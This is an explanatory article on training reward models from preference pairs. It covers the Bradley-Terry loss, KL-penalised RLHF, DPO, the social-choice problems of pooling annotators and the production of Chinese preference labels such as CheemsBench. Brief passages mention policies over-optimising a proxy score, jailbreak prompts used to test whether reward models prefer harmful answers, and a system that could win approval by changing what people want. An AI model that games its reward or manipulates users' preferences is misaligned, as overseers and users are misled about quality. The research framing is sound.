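# Reward models trained on preference pairs as proxies for human values in Chinese-language alignment

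## How a reward model is made from preference pairs

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, usually by giving each answer a score. Developers of large language models train it on human choices, then use its scores where asking a person would be too slow or too expensive. Sometimes they use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers. They also use them to train a language model (the "policy") to write answers that score well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases the score is a proxy reward because it stands in for the human judgement it predicts. How well it does so for Chinese is an open question, since most public data on human choices are in English.

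The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but cannot easily specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip. They showed contractors two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical score, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. Because people could not judge everything the agent did, the researchers fitted a reward function to their choices and trained the agent against it. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

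Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### One labelled comparison

In an invented example, a user types 朋友约我今晚吃饭，我临时去不了，帮我写条微信 ("A friend asked me to dinner tonight and I suddenly can't go; write me a WeChat message"), and a language model produces two candidate messages.

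Answer A is 不好意思，今晚临时有事，去不了啦。改天我请你，地方你挑！ In English: "Sorry, something's come up tonight and I can't make it. Next time's on me, you pick the place!"

Answer B is "尊敬的朋友：因突发事务，本人无法出席今晚的聚餐，特此告知，敬请谅解。" In English, it reads, "Respected friend: owing to an unforeseen matter, I am unable to attend this evening's dinner. You are hereby informed, and your understanding is requested."

Both answers are grammatical and decline the invitation. B reads like an office notice, and a friend who received it might worry that they had done something wrong. An annotator would very likely choose A. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme they used for a Chinese reward model. Annotators score each answer from 0 to 5, then compare any answers with equal scores, marking "g" if the first is better, "b" if the second is better and "s" if they are the same. Our annotator's choice produces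 a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one.

A preference pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not why. It looks the same whether the annotator found the rejected response slightly stiff or insulting.

Developers often collect several pairs at once by asking labellers to rank answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

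### From choices to scores

The step from choices to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

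The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points estimates one player's chance of beating the other. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the chosen answer.

Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator really made:

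loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose that early in training the network gives answer A, which the annotator chose, a score of 0.4 and answer B a score of 1.4. The gap is −1, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. If A later scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1, the predicted probability is 73%, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

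| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability. The network therefore changes a lot in response to pairs it gets badly wrong and hardly at all in response to pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a mislabelled pair also looks like a bad mistake and gets a strong correction. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

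The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the WeChat prompt would not change the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *Direct Preference Optimization*: two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences. So a score of 2 on one prompt and 3 on another does not, by itself, show that the second answer is better. Developers set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero, and Wen and colleagues added a penalty on large scores. The formula also assumes that a single scale can represent everybody's preferences, a strong assumption that causes several problems.

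The loss also does not specify *why* A should beat B. A is warmer than B, but it is also shorter and ends in an exclamation mark, so a network that rewarded exclamation marks would fit this pair too. Only other pairs, in which the warmer answer is longer or has no exclamation mark, can separate these explanations.

### Where the score comes from

The most common design is the classifier reward model, which many papers call "discriminative". Developers start with an existing language model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (its hidden representation) and then uses a final layer to turn that list into probabilities for the next token, a word or piece of a word. They replace the final layer with a much smaller one that has one weight for each number in the list. The new layer multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get the score. Most of the reward model's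 ability to handle Chinese therefore comes from the original language model, and training on preference pairs determines which of the distinctions already in the representation affect the score.

A generative reward model keeps the ability to write text. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model receives fixed instructions, the user's prompt and both answers. It writes an explanation and then a verdict, A or B, and the log probability it assigns to that letter can serve as the score. For the dinner message, the explanation might mention that B is too formal for a friend. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler variant that handles one answer at a time. The model is asked whether the answer is good, and the probability it assigns to the token "Yes" is the score.

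Preference pairs do not contain a written explanation, so it has to come from another source. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) took pairs from public preference collections and used Qwen3.5, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write a structured evaluation of each pair, with criteria, a verdict on each criterion and a final preference. The researchers discarded every evaluation whose final preference contradicted the dataset's label, which left about 109,000 pairs. This filter checks only the final preference, so an evaluation that reaches the right one for a poor reason still passes.

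*GRAM* (2025) found that classifier models did better on test data that resembled their training data, while generative models did better on unfamiliar data. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern across languages in *M-REWARDBENCH*, which translated an English test into 23 other languages. Generative models' scores fell by about 3% on average, and classifier models' scores by more than 8%. The generative models tested included general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 Turbo, so their advantage may come from size and broad training as well as design.

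### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Wen and colleagues used N = 32. For the dinner message, the language model would write 32 drafts and the user would see one, so the system would use extra computation on the other 31. Best-of-N doesn't change the language model, so it can only select from answers the model could already write.

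RLHF changes the language model instead. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 on demonstration answers that labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts. Next they trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of those that scored well. This step used no human labels, so no person could supply what the reward model had failed to learn from the rankings.

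An unrestrained policy would chase high scores wherever it could find them, including among strange texts that no annotator ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The policy maximises

average of [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the deduction is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 3 but has become about 22,000 times likelier than before (a logarithm of 10) loses a full point and counts as 2. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate,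 and it stops the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer. It slows over-optimisation, the point at which the score keeps rising and quality does not, without ruling it out.

A generative reward model fits this procedure less neatly because it produces a written judgement, while reinforcement learning needs a number. *RRC* (2026) derives the number from rankings that involve a set of anchor responses, and reports that results improve with more anchors and more computation for judging.

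### A reward model inside the policy

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward function r, the best policy is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that everything adds up to one. Turned around, the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

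The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can then apply the resulting loss directly to the policy, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). A policy trained this way contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, with β again at 0.1, the gap is only 0.14 and the predicted preference for A is 53%. A gap of 1 requires the ratio between the two probabilities to grow by a factor of about 22,000, though the change per token is modest when spread over a few dozen tokens.

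The implicit model and the classifier model are nearly identical in design, but they behaved very differently when Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models on the same data with the same loss. In one experiment, the chosen answers agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds learned this perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the classifier models still ordered every pair correctly, while the implicit models got about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

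The reason is that training changes different things in the two kinds of model. In a classifier model, it adjusts weights on a representation of meaning, so the score of a paraphrase with a similar representation changes along with the original's. In an implicit model, it raises the probability of particular tokens at the expense of others that could fill the same position. A policy that learns to favour 不好意思 ("sorry") at the start of the dinner message may therefore come to disfavour 抱歉, another ordinary way to say it. On a general chat dataset, implicit models were also less robust than classifier models when the researchers paraphrased the answers or translated them into French and Spanish, though they remained competitive when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The researchers did not test Chinese, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in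 a large Chinese system is unknown. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about applying results from one kind of reward model to another.

### The chain of substitutions

The phrase "aligning a model with human values" leaves out four substitutions that developers make between what people value and what a trained policy does. Each rests on an assumption that can fail without any visible sign in the training loss.

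Training a reward model on preference pairs starts by using people's considered judgements as a proxy for their values. This assumes that what people care about shows up when they carefully compare two texts. That is mostly true for a message about dinner, but with medical advice or a chatbot that someone talks to every night, much of what matters happens after the reading, and comparing the texts may not reveal it.

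An annotator's choice under instructions then stands in for the considered judgement. This assumes that a paid worker, with limited time and somebody else's guidelines, chooses as a thoughtful reader would. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same people would have produced a different reward model if they had followed the evaluation instructions during training. The researchers also suspect that their model hedged on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

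Next, a fitted score is used as a stand-in for the annotators' choices. This works only if the choices fit on one scale and the network has learned something that carries over to new prompts and other people. Ouyang and colleagues tested the second requirement by splitting their labellers into five groups. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small drop is encouraging, but all the labellers came through the same hiring process, so the result offers little guidance about readers in Chengdu or Taipei.

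Finally, a policy's high score is taken to mean that people would choose its answers. That is true only if the score stays accurate on the new answers that optimisation is meant to produce.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". This is much narrower than claiming alignment with human values, and it seems the right place to start.

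### Why Chinese is a revealing case

Gureja and colleagues group Chinese with English as a resource-rich language. A poor Chinese reward model therefore can't be explained by a shortage of online text, which leaves language models barely able to handle some other languages. Chinese developers also build some of the models that reward-model research worldwide depends on. Razin and colleagues used Qwen models in their experiments, and a Qwen model wrote the evaluations for *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

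The preference dataset of Ouyang and colleagues was more than 96% English. A newer public collection of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, covers 126 languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that this collection is 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that existing benchmarks for reward models also focused on English, and that Chinese preference datasets were mostly small or confined to particular tasks.

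A reward model can therefore process Chinese well but have been trained on very little evidence of what Chinese readers prefer. When such a model ranks the office notice above the friendly message, the cause is less likely to be poor Chinese than whose choices it learned from and which language those people were judging in. Poor Chinese may still contribute in some cases. Wen and colleagues noticed that some open models, especially the Llama series, slipped into other languages or produced garbled text when answering Chinese prompts, and several well-known reward models are built on Llama.

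## Why a learned score can differ from what people value

A reward model's score differs from what people value partly because labels are too few or careless. Theorists have focused on the difference that would remain with unlimited data, because spending more on annotation cannot remove it.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the level of the scores on each prompt arbitrary, and tests made of preference pairs cannot check that level either. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores changes neither its pairwise accuracy nor its ranking of the answers to each prompt. These additions do change the share of score variation that lies between prompts, and can move it anywhere from zero to almost all. Two reward models could therefore tie on a pairwise benchmark and disagree completely about which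 prompts received good answers.

The training objective doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts, which matters most when every candidate is bad. Suppose a user asks for a couplet for a shop opening (开业对联) and all 32 drafts break the tonal rules. Best-of-N still returns one of them, and its score may not be low compared with the scores for other prompts. It may still be low, because the network computes all its scores with the same weights, but a developer can't rely on that to detect when no draft is good enough.

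Numerical ratings would fix the level. If a developer trains the model to reproduce ratings, a shift raises the loss, and *Poolwise* shows that training pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. Annotators in Wen and colleagues' Chinese scheme do give each answer a score from 0 to 5, and a developer who keeps only the resulting pairs throws the level away. The trouble is that people find it much harder to give calibrated scores than to say which answer they prefer, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

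Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine the gaps between their scores, but only under an assumption about noise in annotators' choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that noisy choices carry information about how far apart two options are, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only their order. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split implies a gap of 0.41. If every annotator prefers the same answer, no finite gap fits perfectly, and training keeps widening the gap until some other constraint stops it. The annotators might all have preferred that answer because of one corrected typo, so a wide gap indicates how consistently they agree rather than how much they care about the difference.

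### Pooling people who disagree

Labels come from many people, and developers usually pool them without including in the reward model's input who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the objective in the annotator's instructions. They proved that with unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the fitted score ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer.

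In an invented example, raters compare three answers to the prompt 过年亲戚问我工资多少，怎么回？ ("A relative asks at New Year how much I earn. What do I say?"). Answer A is a witty comeback, B is a polite deflection and C is a wordier version of B. The wit appeals to 55% of raters, who rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 45% find it rude and rank them B, C, A. Each pair of answers gets the same number of comparisons.

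Option A beats option B by 55 to 45 and beats option C by the same margin, while B beats C every time. Adding up the win rates gives A 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, B 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45, and C 0.45 + 0 = 0.45. The fitted score therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects of Borda counting, which can fail to rank first the option that beats every other one head to head.

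Solving for the scores themselves gives about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and the predictions look like this:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the one for A against B is on the wrong side of 50%. But each answer's predicted win rates add up to its observed total. For A, they are 0.37 and 0.73, which add up to 1.10. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), proves that these totals must match at the minimum of the loss. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong because the model has to fit them all with one score per answer.

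There is a reasonable case for putting B first, since nobody ranks it last and a chatbot that offends 45% of its users has a problem. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Favouring bland options may be acceptable for a message to a relative, but it seems a bad choice for a poem.

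Comparisons don't record how strongly each group feels, which is the information needed to settle the matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth ten points to each of the 20% who need it and everyone else loses one point, the average gain is 1.2 points. But four votes in five go against the information, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score. The researchers show that Borda counting in effect replaces each person's liking for an answer with its percentile among the available answers before averaging, which reduces the weight of extreme needs. They add that the opposite policy, catering to whoever feels most strongly, could be quite dangerous.

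They also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many it receives. Halpern and colleagues explain that a 50–50 vote can come from a population that is indifferent between two answers or from one that is evenly split, with strong preferences on both sides. The fitted score does rank answers by average benefit if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. This condition might hold for two explanations of how to reset a router, but it fails for the witty comeback, which divides people far more than B or C does.

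The ranking of A and B also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons, even if no one's opinion of A or B changes. Without C, A comes first, 55 to 45. If C stays and eight near-copies of A are added, which raters can't tell from the original, A's total rises to 5.10 against 5.05 for B, and A again comes first. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially natural in reward modelling because language models produce paraphrases in bulk. They describe a weighted loss that gives less weight to crowded clusters of similar answers. It works, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

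Routine data cleaning can change which answer scores highest. Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority label. The fitted score then ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then A ranks first with two wins. Keeping only the majority label therefore changes the voting system, even when the developer thinks of it as removing noise.

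Raters can also exploit Borda counting. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, their favourite, A, would win with 1.10, against 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, and they would need to coordinate. Groups that vote on a public website might have a reason to do it and be able to coordinate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learning method from Kleine Buening and colleagues that is approximately proof against such manipulation.

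### Keeping the disagreement

Giving each answer a distribution of scores is one way to avoid hiding the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. One version of the model outputs a mean and a variance for each answer, and another outputs probabilities for a fixed set of score values. A wide distribution indicates that something outside the text affected people's choices.

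They tried it on a public dataset from the American developer Anthropic, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They removed the information about which criterion applied to each pair. They then used jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness pairs did so 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness pairs 3.7%, and one trained on the mixture 25.1%. The distributional models did reveal the mixing. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation on the separate halves, but 0.53 on the mixture.

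Ranking answers by the mean of the distribution didn't help. With fixed score values, the harmful answer came out ahead 32.1% of the time, more often than with the ordinary model. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions cut the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The benefit therefore depends on giving lower scores to answers people disagree about. This is sensible for instructions on making weapons, but it would penalize the witty comeback even more heavily than Borda counting does.

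Another problem is technical. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that preference pairs cannot determine both the mean and the variance of each answer's score, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality and so sort answers into roughly "bad", "normal" and "good". The two thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns. On four datasets with divided annotators, they report improvements in both the reward models and the policies trained with them.

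Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, though, so the researchers took them from other reward models or from language models used as judges. The proof holds for any source of labels that follows the assumed distribution. But if a judge model represents Chinese readers inaccurately, its thresholds will put their disagreement on a scale that is precise but misleading.

Developers can also collect more comparisons from each annotator. According to Halpern and colleagues, two per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions, which is impossible with only one. A developer could then optimise for the average, the worst-off group or any other stated goal. This requires keeping track of who gave which label, and somebody still has to pick the goal.

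A more radical remedy is to give up the single score. No single score can represent majorities that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which can happen even when every individual is consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that under general preferences such circles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, looked for them in 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes among 32 chatbots. Of the variation in log odds, 4.2% was circular, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average. That is enough to reject every single score (p = 0.008), but the best one lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. When Xing counted ties as half wins, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The analysis also compared whole chatbots across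 many prompts, so it reveals little about disagreement on any one prompt.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a reward model that can represent circular preferences by giving each answer an embedding, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to win as often as possible against the strongest opposing policy. When majority preferences are circular, the policy spreads its probability over several answers. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator gives one comparison, Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee against losing average benefit, which the ordinary method lacks.

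On the New Year prompt, however, A beats every other response, so Nash learning would always give A, and 45% of users would always get their last choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for policies that represent groups in proportion to their size. Here, that would mean giving A about 55% of the time and B about 45%. Each of these methods follows a coherent idea of fairness, and the comparisons can't determine which idea is right.

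### When a choice is poor evidence

Raters are often in a hurry or can't check the answer. For example, a worker might ask how much compensation the law requires after a dismissal (被公司辞退，能拿多少补偿？). One reply applies the right formula, and another is more fluent but applies the wrong one. An annotator with a minute to spare will probably judge the replies by their prose and prefer the incorrect one.

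Xing models this with limited attention. In simplified notation, the log odds of a choice are d + a·Δ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, a is the share of that difference that affects the choice, and d is a default bias, such as a preference for a familiar format. Suppose careful raters would prefer the correct legal answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a Δ of about 3. If only a tenth of that difference affects the choice and there is no default bias, raters choose the correct answer 57% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.3, just as it would for two answers of nearly equal quality. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hard to see, but the labels look the same in both cases.

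More data can help, but the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows with 1/a², so at a tenth of full attention it takes about a hundred times as many. If a and d are unknown, no amount of data is enough. Xing proves that any set of true values can then account for the observed choices, given suitable defaults. A larger network or a better statistical prior does not help, because the labels do not contain the missing information.

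Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, careful thought puts A above B above C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others. At one setting, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Each option's win rates add up to 1.20 for A and 1.28 for B, so the fitted score puts B first. The arithmetic is the same as in the New Year case, but there the raters wanted different things, whereas here they want the same thing and notice some differences more easily than others. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell which cause is at work, although conflicting preferences call for a decision about fairness and uneven attention calls for more time or expert annotators.

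Decision times might help to separate them. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so decision times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. How strongly the true difference was linked to people's choices also varied sixfold between participants. Judging angles is very different from judging legal advice, where a fast answer might show only that the annotator skipped the hard part. Still, annotation platforms typically record decision times already, so releasing them would take little extra work.

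### Are preferences the right target?

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that preferences are the wrong thing to align a system with. This objection would apply even if raters had unlimited time and perfect attention. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in place of values to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want.

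In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. Values such as honesty, humour and health are "thick" because the words for them describe something as well as express approval of it. People construct preferences from such values for particular occasions, so a preference recorded without its reasons is a poor guide to what the same person would want in a new situation. The 45% who rejected the witty comeback may care about respect for elders or may have thought the joke was poor, and these reasons lead to different choices on the next prompt.

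They also argue that people sometimes cannot rank two options because the values at stake have no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, which a single score cannot represent. In Wen and colleagues' Chinese scheme, the label "s", for answers that are the same, would have to cover both equally good answers and answers that cannot be ranked because their values have no common measure.

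*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system, so a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A system that satisfies people by changing what they want scores as well as one that respects what they wanted before. According to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a system that learns only from observed choices may imitate people's oversights when it should support their interests.

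Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate those norms. A legal chatbot would then have to give the correct formula even if most users preferred a fluent but incorrect one.

Defenders of comparisons reply that people recognise good behaviour much more reliably than they can specify it. Halpern and colleagues give this as the original reason for learning from feedback, and it was Christiano and colleagues' reason too. Written norms also face the problem of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that a "constitution" of principles for a model is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must still use judgement when the principles conflict. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that formal theories of moral reasoning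 must ultimately answer to human judgements.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They object to treating the score as a measure of what is good for a person overall. The defenders show that comparisons are good evidence, but this doesn't make satisfying preferences the goal. A developer could accept both points by asking annotators which answer is more honest, or more suitable for an elderly relative, and keeping those judgements separate. The disagreement then depends on how much of people's values such questions can capture and who chooses them. For a general chatbot that answers legal, medical and personal questions, the critics seem to me to have the stronger case, because developers are using the score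 outside the narrow tasks the critics accept.

### Fitting the labels for the wrong reasons

Unlike these problems, misgeneralisation can be reduced with better-chosen data. A reward model misgeneralises when its score fits the labels but depends on features that merely correlate with quality. Suppose the better answers in a Chinese dataset contain more four-character idioms (成语) because better writers happen to use them. A reward model that counts idioms will then rank most of the pairs correctly, but it will also give a high score to a bad answer full of idioms.

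Pukdee and colleagues identify a case in which the target of training is known exactly. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources, the Bradley-Terry formula holds perfectly, and the ideal score is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the source of chosen answers and the source of rejected answers would produce y. They note that developers can arrange this on purpose, with one "good" and one "bad" generator. The formula also shows the risk. If a strong language model writes all the chosen answers and a weak one all the rejected answers, the ideal score measures how much a text resembles the strong model's output. That includes its accuracy, but also its favourite phrases and its habit of ending with an offer of more help.

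Limits on what the network can represent cause a different kind of failure. An extreme example is a reward model that registers only the length of an answer. If annotators prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the model learns to reward length, and it then scores the longer answer higher even when every annotator preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues present a general theorem of this kind for models that put a trainable final layer on a fixed representation. For a broad family of losses, including the usual one, the fitted score reverses a unanimous preference in some populations. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons at once, so it can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit many others. Later work extended the result to richer models. The result establishes that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in networks with thousands of features that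 training can also adjust.

The obvious remedy is to add pairs that separate quality from the features that usually accompany it, such as the same answer with and without idioms. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this should work. Under idealised assumptions, the error in the learned weights depends mainly on the number of attributes that cause quality and the number of added examples. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, so a developer need not find and remove every misleading feature.

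But someone must first decide which attributes belong on the list of causes. Correct arithmetic clearly does. For the reply to the relative at New Year, the 45% would include politeness, while many of the 55% would leave it off as a matter of style.

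## How Chinese preference labels are produced, and under what instructions

Annotators rarely decide for themselves what makes a reply good, such as whether politeness counts when answering a nosy relative. Their employers give them scoring tables and settle their disputes, and Chinese regulators restrict which answers can be preferred on certain topics. In one collection of a million Chinese pairs, language models chose all the preferred answers. The labels are therefore evidence of what particular employers, regulators or models favour, rather than of what Chinese readers like in general.

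### Three answers at a time

Wen and colleagues, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu, built CheemsBench, a test for reward models, and CheemsPreference, a training set. For CheemsBench, they took 1,146 prompts from public Chinese datasets and 1,346 from real users' requests. They collected five answers to each prompt from models such as Qwen2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because language models wrote all the answers, even the preferred one may fall short of what a careful writer would accept.

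Twenty-nine professional annotators, each with a bachelor's degree, compared the answers three at a time. Each annotator completed about 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes each, and could look up facts. This partly addresses Xing's worry about inattentive raters, since an annotator has time to check a legal formula.

For each prompt, different annotators independently completed five tasks, comparing three neighbouring answers in each. A row of five answers has only three sets of three neighbours, so the row presumably wraps around to give ABC, BCD, CDE, DEA and EAB. Neighbours such as A and B would then appear together in two tasks, and answers two places apart, such as A and C, in only one.

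Two annotators first label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. One team then verifies 30% of the labels, a second team independently verifies another 30%, and the researchers validate the result. The teams also plant samples with agreed answers among the review tasks to keep reviewers attentive. Annotators can reach the required 90% through discussion, so it doesn't mean that they agree more than Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, whose measured agreement was 73%. The comparable figure would be their agreement before discussion, which the paper doesn't give.

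### How contradictions become ties

Careful annotators can still contradict one another. In an invented example, five of them compare answers to the prompt 奶奶八十大寿，帮我写句祝福 ("My grandmother is turning eighty; write me a greeting"):

| Answers in the task | Annotator's order, best first |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B, C, D | B, D, C |
| C, D, E | D, C, E |
| D, E, A | D, A, E |
| E, A, B | A, B, E |

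Each annotator is consistent, but together they put A above B, B above D, and D above A. Wen and colleagues resolve such conflicts with an algorithm that draws an arrow from the better answer to the worse one for every judgement, then searches for loops. It merges all the answers in a loop into a single point and repeats this until no loops remain. Here A, B and D merge, which leaves a three-way tie for first place, followed by C and then E. Seven of the ten pairs are still ordered, close to the real averages of 6.8 for public prompts and 7.3 for users' prompts.

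The researchers reason that answers in a loop are of comparable quality, which is probably often true. But a loop can also come from a difference in taste, for example if A is a classical couplet and D is a plain, affectionate sentence. Merging the answers makes them look tied in either case. It also discards the agreement between the two annotators who compared A with B, both of whom preferred A.

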